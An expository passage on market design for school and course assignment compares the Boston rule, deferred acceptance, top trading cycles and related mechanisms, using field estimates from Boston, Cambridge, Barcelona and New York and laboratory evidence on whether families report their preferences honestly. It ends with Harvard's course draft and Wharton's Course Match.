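The district's 2004 guide advised parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools". The West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer group of about 180 members, recommended two tactics in the minutes of its introductory meeting in October 2003. Parents could put a school first that they liked and that was undersubscribed, or gamble on a popular school and put a safe one second. In e-mails, members counted the siblings due to enter a school that year and asked one another who planned to list it first.

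District officials were not sure at first that parents ranked strategically. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) recall asking them which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. When asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, the officials said of course not, because nobody could get in without priority.

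The district gave the economists its records, which contained families' lists but not their true preferences. The economists therefore looked for a way of ranking schools that would be a mistake whatever a family preferred. A school is overdemanded if more students list it first than it has seats. All its seats fill in the first round, so a family that lists it second has no chance there and may lose its third choice to students who listed that school second. Families who understood this would avoid listing an overdemanded school second.

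| School | Open to | Seats | Listed it first | Listed it second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyndon | West Zone | 50 | 151 | 45 |
| Quincy | North Zone | 112 | 187 | 35 |
| Timilty | Whole city | 263 | 618 | 536 |

At the Lyndon and the Quincy, both elementary schools, far fewer families ranked the school second than first. The drop was much smaller at other schools in the same zones. The Timilty, a middle school, had no such steep drop, and 536 families ranked it second even though it could not admit them. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues suggest that parents interested in citywide schools had no neighborhood group to warn them.

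Of the 15,135 students in the 2001–02 data, 2,910 (19%) listed overdemanded schools as both their first and second choices. Of these, 782 (27%) got none of the schools on their list, compared with fewer than 2% of all other students. Much of that gap would exist under any rule, because these families wanted schools that were hard to get into. Rerunning the assignment with one list changed gives a better measure of the harm. Sixty-three of the 782 would have got a school on their list if they had deleted their second choice, and 46 of those 63 were applying for ninth grade. This is a lower bound on the harm, since it covers one kind of mistake and one way to correct it. If they had deleted their first choice instead, 308 of the 782 would have got a listed school, though some may have thought that choice worth the risk.

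Districts like to publish the share of applicants who get their first choice, but that figure does not show strategic ranking. In Boston in 2001–02, 78% of elementary, 77% of middle and 86% of high school applicants got the school they had listed first. As Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues pointed out in *The Boston Public School Match*, the school a family lists first may not be the one it likes best.

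At a public hearing in June 2005, a parent who had been through the process twelve times with four children said he advised callers, "don't make your first choice your first choice". This made them angry, he said, but the rule did more harm to parents who never heard the advice. Superintendent Thomas Payzant argued that a strategy-proof rule would level the playing field by reducing the harm to parents who strategized badly or not at all. In July the School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance. England banned the Boston rule in 2007, as Sönmez (2023) describes in *Minimalist Market Design*. Seattle, however, dropped deferred acceptance after about ten years and returned to a version of the Boston rule.

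### Who gains when only some families strategize

The leader of the West Zone Parents Group opposed the reform, telling the hearing, "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources" so that parents could make an informed choice. This opposition would be hard to explain if every family had been strategic, because theory predicts that all of them would then do at least as well under deferred acceptance. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) explain it by assuming that some students are sincere and list schools honestly, while others are sophisticated and choose the list that is best for them given everyone else's.

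Suppose instead that student 3 also prefers A to B and B to C, so that all three students have the same preferences. If they all rank honestly, student 2 gets A in the first round, and student 1 gets B in the second because student 1 has priority there over student 3. But if student 3 is sophisticated and lists B first, student 3 gets B in the first round. Student 1, who ranked honestly and had the highest priority at B, then gets C.

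Pathak and Sönmez prove that this pattern holds generally. They study Nash equilibria, in which no sophisticated student could do better by changing their own list. The equilibrium outcomes are exactly those without justified envy under modified priorities, which place each sincere student behind every sophisticated student at every school except the sincere student's favorite. Every sophisticated student therefore does at least as well in the best equilibrium of the Boston rule as under deferred acceptance. Sincere students can also gain, but only at the expense of other sincere students. In the original example, student 3 got B over student 1 because student 3 honestly listed it first and student 1 honestly listed it second.

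The parents' group probably benefited more from knowing which schools were filling up than from coordinating its members' lists. Coordination can help under this rule. Suppose Mia prefers school A and has priority at B, while Sam prefers B and has priority at A. If both play safe and rank the school where they have priority first, each gets their second choice, and neither can do better by switching alone. They would both get their first choice if they agreed to switch together. But such cases were very rare in Boston. Pathak and Sönmez took the lists from two later years, when families had no reason to misreport, and randomly labeled between 20% and 80% of the students sincere. In grades of roughly 3,000 students, the best and worst equilibria differed for fewer than 0.4 students on average. Sharing information about which schools were filling up could also hurt the group's members. Pathak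 and Sönmez show that when a sincere student becomes sophisticated, the other sophisticated students never gain in the best equilibrium and may lose.

This argument relies heavily on the assumptions that each school ranks all its applicants without ties and that sophisticated families know everyone's preferences and priorities. For example, student 3 can safely take B from student 1 only by knowing that student 1 will list it second.

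### What a strategic list can reveal

At a hearing in 2004, another parent complained that the reform "takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize". Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2009) developed that complaint into an argument in *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*. Suppose three students compete for three schools with one seat each, and all prefer the schools in the same order. Two students value the schools at 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the third values them at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The schools have no priorities among students, so deferred acceptance assigns the seats by lottery, and each student has an expected value of 1/3.

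Under the Boston rule, the third student does best by listing the middle school first and is certain to get it, which is worth 0.4. The other two each have an even chance of getting the best school, and that chance is also worth 0.4. All three are better off because listing a popular school first is risky, so students who care less about it leave it to those who care more. Random serial dictatorship did not produce this kind of improvement when Mia, Sam and Lee wanted the same time slots.

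The general proof assumes that all students rank the schools in the same order and that there are no priorities. Deferred acceptance then gives each of n students a q/n chance at any school that fills its q seats. The same schools fill up under the Boston rule, so the average student's chance at each is also q/n. A student can get exactly this average chance by copying the strategy of a classmate drawn at random. Each student's equilibrium strategy must be at least as good for them as copying, so nobody is worse off than under deferred acceptance. Students need to know only how preferences are distributed, not what each classmate wants. The proof also assumes that they respond optimally and that students with the same values use the same strategy.

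Honest students may also benefit, because strategic students avoid the popular schools. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda double the example to six students and two seats per school, replacing each original student with one honest and one strategic student.

| Students | Expected value, deferred acceptance | Expected value, Boston rule |
|---|---|---|
| Four with values 0.8, 0.2, 0 (two honest, two strategic) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
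| Strategic student with values 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Honest student with values 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The only loser is the honest student who would have been content with the middle school and did not list it first.

Boston fits these conditions only partly. Families' preferences there were similar, though not identical. In 2007–08, under deferred acceptance, 8 of 26 schools were overdemanded at ninth grade, compared with about 22 if families' preferences had been unrelated. The condition on priorities fits much worse, since in 2001–02 fewer than a third of students got their seats without any priority. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda answer that the Boston rule also weakens neighborhood priority, because a family must give it up to try for a better school elsewhere. This opens seats to children from areas with poor schools. In their example with neighborhood priorities, four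 of six students do better under the Boston rule than under deferred acceptance, one does worse and one does equally well.

Real school priorities fall between the two models because they strongly affect admission but leave many students tied. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) study large random markets of this kind and find that many sincere and many sophisticated students prefer the Boston rule, while many of each prefer deferred acceptance. Theory alone therefore can't settle which rule is better for families.

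### Estimates from three cities

In field studies, researchers have to infer what families want from lists that may be strategic. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, treat this as the central challenge for empirical work on school choice. Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, addressed it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where about 400 children a year entered kindergarten through a version of the Boston rule. Families could list three schools and had priority at the two schools nearest their home. To balance schools by income, the district also reserved separate seats for children who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches and for those who did not.

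Agarwal and Somaini first tested whether families ranked strategically by comparing those just inside and just outside the line where priority at a school ends. These families live almost equally far from the school, so their rankings should barely differ if they are honest. But the probability of listing the school first was 5.75 percentage points lower just outside the line. For paid-lunch children and competitive schools, the drop was 11 points. The probability hardly changed at a placebo line, where priority stayed the same.

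Agarwal and Somaini then treated each list as a choice among lotteries. They estimated the admission chances for every possible list by repeatedly redrawing the other applicants from the data and rerunning the assignment. A family's choice of list revealed something about how much it valued each school, which they measured in miles of travel. They estimate that 83% of children got the school they listed first, but only 72% got their true first choice. The most sought-after school, Graham & Parks, was the true first choice of about 25% of children, but the model predicts that only 16% would list it first.

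Whether the Boston rule served families better than deferred acceptance depends on what families believed about their chances. The table shows the average advantage of Cambridge's rule under four assumptions. A minus sign means deferred acceptance was better.

| Assumption about families | All children (miles) | Paid lunch | Free or reduced lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, with accurate beliefs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
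| Strategic, but unaware that chances differ by priority and lunch status | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Strategic, with beliefs based on last year's chances | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Honest | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.01 |

The Boston rule's advantage is thus worth at most about 130 meters of travel per child. If families act on outdated beliefs, the gain falls by more than half and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates also leave out the time families spend finding out which schools are competitive. Agarwal and Somaini could not measure that time, and it might easily outweigh so small a gain.

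The Cambridge data also bear on the claim that strategic families gain by making honest ones worse off. In a version of the model with both types, about a third of families ranked honestly, and the average honest family still preferred Cambridge's rule. Honest families had a better chance at their favorite school because strategic families avoided it, which outweighed what they lost at their second and third choices. This supports Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda. But the model assumes that honest and strategic families have the same preferences on average, and that strategic families know their chances exactly.

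In Barcelona, the estimated gain from the Boston rule was larger. Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell (2020), in *Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices*, used the city's application records to estimate families' preferences and the share of families who were strategic. In their model, strategic families have accurate beliefs about their admission chances and build the best list by working backwards from the last place to the first. A switch to deferred acceptance would have hurt more families than it helped and lowered average welfare by the equivalent of 1,020 euros. A switch to top trading cycles, which in effect lets students swap priorities, would have raised it by 460 euros. Both rules are strategy-proof, so honest reporting itself does not explain the loss under deferred acceptance.

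Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, measured families' beliefs instead of assuming them. They asked families in New Haven, Connecticut, where strategic ranking also helped, about their chances of admission and compared the answers with the actual chances. The beliefs were often wrong, and families acted on them when they filled in their lists. When the researchers put these beliefs into their model, switching to deferred acceptance with honest lists raised average welfare. When they assumed accurate beliefs, the switch lowered it. This suggests that the estimates for Barcelona, and the most favorable ones for Cambridge, may be too favorable to the Boston rule. A family that misjudges its chances may give up a school it badly wants and could have had, and its list then misleads the district about how much it values that school.

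## What strategy-proof school assignment costs, and whether families report honestly under it

The comparisons from Cambridge, Barcelona and New Haven assumed that families rank schools honestly under deferred acceptance. No family can get a better school by misreporting under that rule. But this guarantee means that some students miss schools they could have had without making anyone else worse off, and many people misreport anyway.

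### How deferred acceptance works

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1962. Most districts that assign school places centrally now use it, including New York City, which adopted it to match more than 90,000 students a year to high schools.

1. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
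2. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares its new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the ones with the highest priority and rejects the others, including students it held before.
3. This continues until no school rejects anyone or the rejected students have no schools left on their lists. The provisional seats then become final.

In the Boston example, student 1 reports honestly and is rejected by school A, then applies to B and takes student 3's seat because student 1 has higher priority there. Under the Boston rule, student 1 could secure that seat only by submitting a strategic list.

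If the lists are honest, nobody has justified envy, because any student who prefers another school to their own has already applied there, and that school rejected them for students with higher priority. Economists call an assignment *stable* if nobody has justified envy and no student would prefer an empty seat to their assignment.

Listing a popular school first doesn't hurt a student's chances at other schools, because a student it rejects competes for the next school on equal terms with those who listed that school first. To show that no other lie helps, one can use the theorem that, for given lists and priorities, all stable assignments give seats to the same students. Suppose a student could get school S by lying but does worse with an honest list.

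- The assignment that follows the lie would also be stable if the student had listed only S. By the theorem, the student then has a seat in every stable assignment for that one-school list.
- Now cut the honest list off just below S. Deferred acceptance runs as before until S rejects the student, who has nowhere left to apply and gets no seat. This assignment would also be stable if the student had listed only S.

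The two conclusions contradict each other, so no such lie exists. In effect, the other students' lists and the priorities determine which schools a student can get into, and the rule assigns the student to whichever of those schools they ranked highest.

The guarantee assumes that students can list as many schools as they like. New York allows only 12, so a student who wants to list more has to leave some out and may sensibly drop a school that is hard to get into. The limit affects a minority, since between 72% and 80% of applicants listed fewer than 12.

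### The price in New York

Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each. Student 1 prefers B, then A, then C, while students 2 and 3 prefer A, then B, then C. School A gives priority to student 1, then 3, then 2. School B gives priority to student 2, then 1, then 3.

| Round | Applications | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student 1 to B, students 2 and 3 to A | A rejects student 2 |
| 2 | Student 2 to B | B rejects student 1 |
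| 3 | Student 1 to A | A rejects student 3 |
| 4 | Student 3 to B | B rejects student 3 |
| 5 | Student 3 to C | None |

Student 1 gets A and student 2 gets B, although each would rather have the other's seat. If they swapped, both would have their first choice and student 3 would still have C. Student 3's application to A prevents this by setting off a chain of rejections. Student 3 is also rejected from A in the end, so the application hurts the other two and gains student 3 nothing. But the swap would give student 3 justified envy, because student 3 has higher priority at A than student 2.

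How serious that objection is depends on where the priority comes from. If student 3 has a sister at school A, the district may want to honor that priority. If all three students were tied and a lottery ordered them, the swap violates no real priority. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, measured both kinds of loss in New York, where they had helped design the new system. They took eighth graders' lists from 2006–07, ran deferred acceptance with 250 lottery draws, and then looked for exchanges that would help some students and harm none.

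| Assignment | Students with their first choice | Students who gain at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 32,105 | |
| After exchanges that respect real priorities | 32,702 | 1,488 (1.9%) |
| After further exchanges that ignore priorities | 34,708 | 4,297 (5.5%) |

The second set of exchanges would help about 4,300 students but leave almost 35,000 with a claim to a school that had admitted someone it ranked below them. Many New York schools rank applicants themselves, and they might respond by making private arrangements with students they preferred. Schools did something similar under the old system. A deputy chancellor described how a school expecting 100 new students might declare only 40 seats and fill the rest outside the process. In Boston, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found both losses negligible.

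The way a district breaks ties also affects how many students get their first choice. New York officials at first thought it fairer to draw a separate lottery number for each student at each school. In the simulations, this gave about 2,250 fewer students their first choice than a single number per student used at every school, though it left about 190 fewer without a seat. Both methods are strategy-proof, and the city chose the single number.

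The remaining loss is harder to remove. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that, however ties are broken, no strategy-proof rule can always do at least as well as deferred acceptance for every student and sometimes do better for some. To see why in the example, suppose a new rule makes the swap between students 1 and 2 and never leaves anyone worse off than deferred acceptance would. If student 1's true order is B, C, A, deferred acceptance assigns student 1 to C, student 2 to B and student 3 to A. No student can do better without another doing worse, so the new rule must choose this assignment too. But if student 1 pretends to rank A second, the new rule makes the swap and student 1 gets B instead of C.

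The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose the new rule gives a student a school T that they prefer to their seat under deferred acceptance. Now suppose everything is the same except that this student would accept only T. Deferred acceptance gives them no seat in this second case, since otherwise they could have gained in the first case by listing only T. The new rule must also leave them without a seat, because an improvement on deferred acceptance never changes which students have seats. The student can therefore get T by submitting the longer list from the first case.

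In New York, 1,500 students thus get a school they like less because the rule is strategy-proof, and a further 4,300 do because the assignment must be stable. These figures assume that families ranked schools honestly and would submit the same lists under a rule that rewarded some lies.

### Rules that allow the swap

*Top trading cycles* is strategy-proof and Pareto efficient, but not stable. Each student points to their favorite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. The pointers always form at least one closed loop. Every student in a loop gets the school they are pointing to, and the process repeats with the remaining students and seats. In the example, student 1 points to B, B to student 2, student 2 to A, and A to student 1, so student 1 gets B and student 2 gets A. Honesty is safe because a chain of pointers that leads to a student stays in place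 until that student leaves, so students lose nothing by trying for better schools first.

Nobody in this example does worse under top trading cycles than under deferred acceptance, but the theorem implies that somebody does in other cases. New Orleans used top trading cycles for one year before switching to deferred acceptance. Che and colleagues suggest two reasons why districts avoid it: it is hard to explain to parents, and parents may object when it overrides their children's priorities. A student with high priority at school B can trade it for a seat at school A, even if A ranks that student last. In a model with one seat per school and random preferences and priorities, almost all students get their seats through such trades when the market is large. Envy is then justified about as often as under random serial dictatorship, which ignores priorities.

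*Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, which Onur Kesten proposed in 2010, modifies the ordinary rule to remove the useless rejections. A simplified version runs deferred acceptance, finds the schools that never rejected anyone, and makes their assignments final. It then repeats the procedure with the remaining schools and students. In the example, only C never rejects anyone, so student 3 gets C and leaves. Students 1 and 2 then get their first choices. Kesten's original version asks students beforehand whether they will waive any priority that turns out not to affect their own assignment. In 2019 the Flemish education ministry took the first steps towards adopting the rule.

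If everyone is honest, the rule leaves no student worse off than under deferred acceptance, so by the theorem it cannot be strategy-proof. Student 1 can gain from the lie described above, but only by knowing the other students' lists and the priorities in detail. Chen and Möller (2024), in *Regret-free truth-telling in school choice with consent*, argue that students are unlikely to know this much. They prove that the rule meets a weaker standard, under which honest students never learn enough from the outcome to regret their honesty.

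### Honesty in the laboratory

Whether giving up strategy-proofness loses anything depends on how people behave. In an experiment, researchers can set each person's true preferences by paying them different amounts depending on which school they are assigned, then compare those preferences with the list the person submits. Most experiments have used university students, but Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) recruited 324 parents as well as 216 students for *Experimental School Choice with Parents*.

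Groups of 18 competed for 18 seats at seven schools. Each participant submitted one list and earned between £55 for their first choice and £2 for their last, though half of the students played for half these amounts. Participants knew their own priority at each school and how many others liked it best. The students all faced deferred acceptance. The parents faced deferred acceptance, the efficiency-adjusted rule, or a *rank-minimizing* rule, which ignores priorities and minimizes the sum of everyone's ranks, counting a first choice as 1, a second as 2 and so on.

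| Parents' results | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked all schools honestly | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Got a worse school by misreporting | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Got a better school by misreporting | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Pareto efficient assignments | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| Average rank of assigned school | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Average rank if all had been honest | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.66 |
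| Had justified envy | 14% | 29% | 51% |

The differences in honesty between the rules were not statistically significant. About three quarters of parents misreported under each rule, although 88% had passed a quiz on how their rule worked. Participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to be honest, so misreporting was not confined to people who found the task difficult.

The rules differed much more in the effects of misreporting. Many participants moved a school down their list because they thought it would reject them. Under deferred acceptance, this doesn't change their assignment if the school would have rejected them anyway. More than four fifths of the parents who misreported under that rule got the same school they would have gotten with an honest list. Those who got a worse school ended up an average of 2.4 places lower in their true ranking.

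Misreporting also eliminated much of the expected benefit of the other rules. With honest lists, the efficiency-adjusted rule would have beaten deferred acceptance by 0.28 places on average. With the actual lists, the gap was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and twice as many parents had justified envy. The rank-minimizing rule kept a clear advantage of about half a place, but half of the parents had justified envy under it.

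Parents and students were about equally honest under deferred acceptance, but they made different mistakes. Some participants had high enough priority at their favorite school to be certain of a seat if they listed it first. Only 1 of 24 such parents did not list it first, compared with 16 of 48 students.

An earlier experiment in *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) found more honest reporting under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which can be manipulated, than under deferred acceptance. Participants in groups of five ranked five schools over 20 rounds, with full information about everyone's preferences and priorities. The experiment compared the two rules in three markets.

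| Market | Honest under deferred acceptance | Honest under the efficiency-adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can gain by lying under either rule | 43.88% | 67.03% |
| Some can gain under the adjusted rule, which has no useless rejections to remove | 54.65% | 70.29% |
| Some can gain under the adjusted rule, which has useless rejections to remove | 55.04% | 64.36% |

In the first market, 59% of assignments under the adjusted rule were Pareto efficient, compared with 6% under deferred acceptance. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten suggest that people may report honestly because a rule is too complicated to manipulate, or because they trust a rule designed to make them better off. Their experiment could not separate these explanations. Honesty was lower when the rule imposed the priority waiver (62%) than when participants could choose it (71%), so a sense of control may matter too.

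The two experiments differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why their results diverge. Practice is probably not the reason, since honesty in the earlier experiment started high and fell during the first few rounds. One possible reason is that a list of seven schools offers more ways to depart from the exact truth than a list of five. Efficiency under the adjusted rule depends heavily on how many people are honest. When Freer and colleagues replaced randomly chosen lists in their data with honest ones, the share of Pareto efficient assignments under that rule rose from 3% to 33% at 70% honesty, and to 72% at 90% honesty. A district that adopted the rule because of the earlier experiment would be assuming that parents behave like the participants in that experiment.

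Deferred acceptance does not reliably produce more honest reports than the Boston rule, although earlier experiments usually found that it did. *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,022 participants played ten rounds in markets of seven students and three schools. Without appeals, 29% of reports were honest under deferred acceptance and 28% under the Boston rule. Under deferred acceptance, only about 9% of false reports changed the person's own assignment, and every change was for the worse. Under the Boston rule, almost two thirds of false reports changed it, and about 40% of those changes were improvements. Strategy-proofness did not make people honest, but it protected them from one another's tactics and largely from their own.

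### Costly mistakes in real admissions

Some applicants make mistakes in real admissions too, where more is at stake than the small sums paid in experiments. Researchers can find these mistakes, as they did in Boston, by looking for choices that make little sense whatever a person prefers. Israel's match for graduate programs in psychology lets applicants rank the same place with and without a scholarship. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found that applicants often indicated a preference for the place without the scholarship, although the money came with no obligations. In Hungary, Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó found college applicants who applied for a fee-paying place but not for a state-funded place in the same program, although they could have added it for free.

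The US residency match, which assigns new doctors to hospitals, uses a version of deferred acceptance. Alex Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave 1,714 medical students a paid matching task just after they had taken part in the real match, and 23% misreported their preferences in the task. This is indirect evidence about the lists they submitted in the real match, but these students had good reason to have studied the rule.

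Artemov and Pan (2026) note in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* that applicants with poor chances of admission are more likely to misreport. This fits the laboratory finding that people rank schools lower when they don't expect to get in. Many of these misreports do the applicant no harm, but an applicant who underestimates their chances can lose a scholarship or a place they would have won. Misreporting also makes the lists understate how many people want the most selective options. This is a reason for caution about the New York estimates, which are calculated as if the lists were true preferences.

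### Making honesty easier to recognize

Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where a person might first depart from honesty, the worst possible result of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. Random serial dictatorship meets this standard when people choose in person, because each person can take their favorite remaining object on their turn, and any other choice gives them something they like less. It fails the standard when people must submit lists in advance, because an honest list might get someone their last choice and a false one might get them their first. They have to reason through the rule to see that lying cannot help.

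Li tested both versions with small groups dividing cash prizes. The outcome differed from what honest play would have produced in 36% of games when participants submitted lists and in 7% when they picked in turn. Picking in turn suits allocations without priorities, such as time slots on a machine. A district that insists on stability cannot use it, because no obviously strategy-proof rule always produces stable assignments.

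A district can let students apply to one school at a time instead of submitting a ranked list. This version of deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof, yet Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten cite several experiments in which participants were more honest under it than under the standard version.

Another approach keeps the rule but describes it without going through the rounds. The district can tell students that other students' lists and the priorities determine which schools they can get, and that they will receive whichever of those schools they ranked highest. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and colleagues found that many participants could work out the results of deferred acceptance without understanding that honesty was best. This may be why passing a quiz did so little for the parents in Freer and colleagues' experiment. The new description helped participants understand much better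 that honesty was best, but its average effect on their behavior was small.

Direct advice can also help. A laboratory experiment in Hermstrüwer's *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms* (2019) found that explaining the best strategy increased both honesty and stability under deferred acceptance. Similar explanations did not lead participants to play the best strategies under the Boston rule. A practical advantage of strategy-proofness is that a district can truthfully tell every family that it should rank schools honestly. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten gave their participants no such advice, partly because it would have been false for some of them under the efficiency-adjusted rule.

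## Course seats at business schools, from drafts to allocators that learn preferences

A business school has to give each student a whole schedule, often five courses a semester, rather than the single seat a school district gives each child. Its most popular courses have far fewer seats than students who want them. Random serial dictatorship is still strategy-proof if each student takes a full schedule on their turn, but the last students to choose may get no popular courses at all.

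There are few alternatives, as Root and Ahn's result about sequential dictatorships suggests. Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, summarize similar theorems from the 2000s showing that when people each receive several items and pay nothing, essentially only dictatorships are both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient. The theorems concern rules that use no chance beyond an order drawn beforehand, and they generally assume that no student can change another's schedule without changing their own.

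A student who needs only one course can ask for the best one left. When students take turns choosing several courses, the order of their requests matters. A student who takes their favorite course first may find their second choice full by the next turn, even though they could have had both by asking in the opposite order.

### The Harvard draft

Harvard Business School adopted a rule of this kind in the mid-1990s to allocate about 9,000 elective seats a year to some 900 second-year students. It worked like a sports draft. Students submitted ranked lists, and in each of ten rounds a computer gave each student one course, the highest on their list that still had a seat. The order of students was random in the first round and reversed in each later round.

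Suppose Mia, Sam and Lee each need two courses, and courses A, B, C and D have two seats each. Sam likes B best, but he can gain by listing A first.

| Student | True order | All lists honest | Sam lists A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | A, B, C, D | A and B | A and B (chance 2/3) or B and C (1/3) |
| Sam | B, A, C, D | B and C | A and B (2/3) or B and C (1/3) |
| Lee | A, C, D, B | A and C | A and C (2/3) or C and D (1/3) |

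B still has a seat in the second round, so Sam wastes his first turn if he uses it on B. If he lists A first, he gets both of his favorites unless he goes last in the first round, in which case he gets the same courses as with an honest list. Any gain for Sam leaves Mia and Lee worse off.

Budish and Cantillon prove that a similar tactic works in general. A student takes the ten courses they want most and moves those that will fill up above those that won't, keeping the order within each group. In a large class, this never does worse than an honest list. Students need to know only which courses will fill up. The school gave them this information after a compulsory trial run each May, when it published the enrollment in every course and marked how many times over the popular ones had filled.

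Unlike most researchers on school choice, Budish and Cantillon had a record of students' preferences separate from their strategic lists. In early May 2005, the school had asked students to name their five favorite courses, and 456 of those who answered also submitted lists for the real draft in July. Demand changed significantly between the two dates for 41 of 83 courses. It rose only for courses at least twice oversubscribed in the trial run, and fell only for less popular ones.

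Students don't seem to have simply learned which courses were good. In a survey the following January, when nothing was at stake, demand differed from the May survey for only 16% of courses, with no clear link to popularity. Only 163 students answered the January survey, so it could have missed smaller changes. In July, 82% of students submitted lists consistent with a best response to everyone else's.

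To measure the harm, Budish and Cantillon reran the draft as if everyone had been honest. They took each student's top five courses from the May survey and filled in the rest from the July list. This method probably understates how much students misreported. They also simulated random serial dictatorship. An average rank of 5.5 would mean that every student got their ten favorite courses.

| Rule and lists | Students who got their favorite course | Average rank of courses received |
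|---|---|---|
| Draft, honest lists | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft, submitted lists | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship, honest lists | 47% | 8.94 |

Misreporting left 45% of students clearly worse off and 5% clearly better off, whatever their attitude to risk. For the rest, the rankings alone don't show how misreporting affected them. The two most popular courses were the true first choice of 50% of students but came first on 68% of submitted lists, so about a quarter of their seats went to students who preferred another course. Misreporting also left students with courses they would have swapped. Budish and Cantillon found mutually beneficial exchanges for 15% of all seats, or 6% under their strictest checks.

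### Why the honest rule did worse

Harvard's students were nevertheless better off with the draft, which most of them manipulated, than they would have been with random serial dictatorship. If students care about the average rank of their courses and are neutral about risk, 81% of them prefer the draft. Random serial dictatorship would have given 29% of students all ten of their favorite courses, compared with about 1% under the draft. But it would also have given 17% of students courses with an average rank worse than 12, compared with about 1% under the draft.

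Budish and Cantillon call the cause *callousness*. A student with an early turn takes their tenth choice without considering whether it is someone else's first. Suppose Mia and Sam each take two of four courses, each course has one seat, and their preferences are random and unrelated. Mia goes first. The table compares the dictatorship, in which she takes both her courses at once, with a draft.

| | Mia, Mia, Sam, Sam | Mia, Sam, Sam, Mia |
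|---|---|---|
| Average rank of Mia's courses | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average rank of Sam's courses | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| Average for both | 2.0 | 1.9375 |
| Average chance of getting one's favorite | 75% | 87.5% |

When Mia takes her second course early, her average rank improves by 0.5 and Sam's worsens by 0.625, because that course may be the one he wants most. Nobody can undo this afterwards without hurting Mia, so the outcome is Pareto efficient. But before the order is drawn, both of them would choose the draft.

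The gap widens when students need more courses. With many students who have random preferences and need m courses each, the share who get their favorite course approaches 1/2 under random serial dictatorship and 1 − 1/(2m) under a draft with honest reports, which is 95% when m is 10. The loss under random serial dictatorship does not depend on students being risk-averse. It is also separate from the mechanism's ordinal inefficiency when each person receives one object, which can fade as a market grows.

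Budish and Cantillon conclude that Harvard would have made a mistake by insisting on strategy-proofness. But they compare only two rules, and misreporting caused a large enough loss to justify looking for a third. That rule would have to spread good choices evenly, as the draft does, without rewarding such simple lies.

### Schedules bought with artificial money

Eric Budish proposed such a rule in 2011, under the name *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. It works in four steps.

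1. Students report their preferences over schedules.
2. A computer gives each student a budget of artificial money. The budgets are almost equal, with small random differences.
3. The computer looks for a price for each course at which the number of students who want to buy a seat roughly matches the number of seats.
4. Each student gets the schedule they like best among those they can afford.

Suppose four courses have one seat each, and Mia and Sam each need two courses. Both value the courses at 10, 6, 3 and 1. Mia's budget is 1.00 and Sam's is 1.02. The computer can set the prices at 1.01, 0.95, 0.05 and 0. Sam buys the best course and can then add only the free one, so his schedule is worth 11. Mia cannot afford the best course and buys the two in the middle, worth 9. Under a serial dictatorship with Sam first, his schedule would be worth 16 and hers 4.

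If the budgets were equal, both students could afford the best course or neither could. The small difference decides who gets it, but is too small to buy Sam a second popular course. Mia still prefers Sam's schedule to hers, but she would not if his best course were removed. The rule guarantees that removing a single course would end any student's envy of another, a property economists call *envy bounded by a single good*. If budgets could differ without limit, the rule would turn back into random serial dictatorship.

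Prices that fill every course exactly may not exist, but Budish proved that there are always prices that come close. A course's error is the number of seats by which it is overfull or, if its price is positive, underfull. The squares of these errors add up to at most kM/2, where k is the largest number of courses in a schedule and M is the number of courses offered. With k = 8 and M = 300, the limit is 1,200, which allows an error of two seats in every course. The limit does not depend on the number of students, so the errors become negligible relative to course size as courses grow, although two extra students may still be too many for a particular room.

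*Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the version built for the Wharton School, which has about 1,700 business students and up to 350 courses a semester. After finding approximate prices, Course Match raises the price of the most overfull course and repeats this until no course is overfull. That leaves some seats empty, so it increases everyone's budget slightly and lets students buy the empty seats one after another. The school can also set a target of 36 students for a room that holds 40, so that a small excess over the target still fits.

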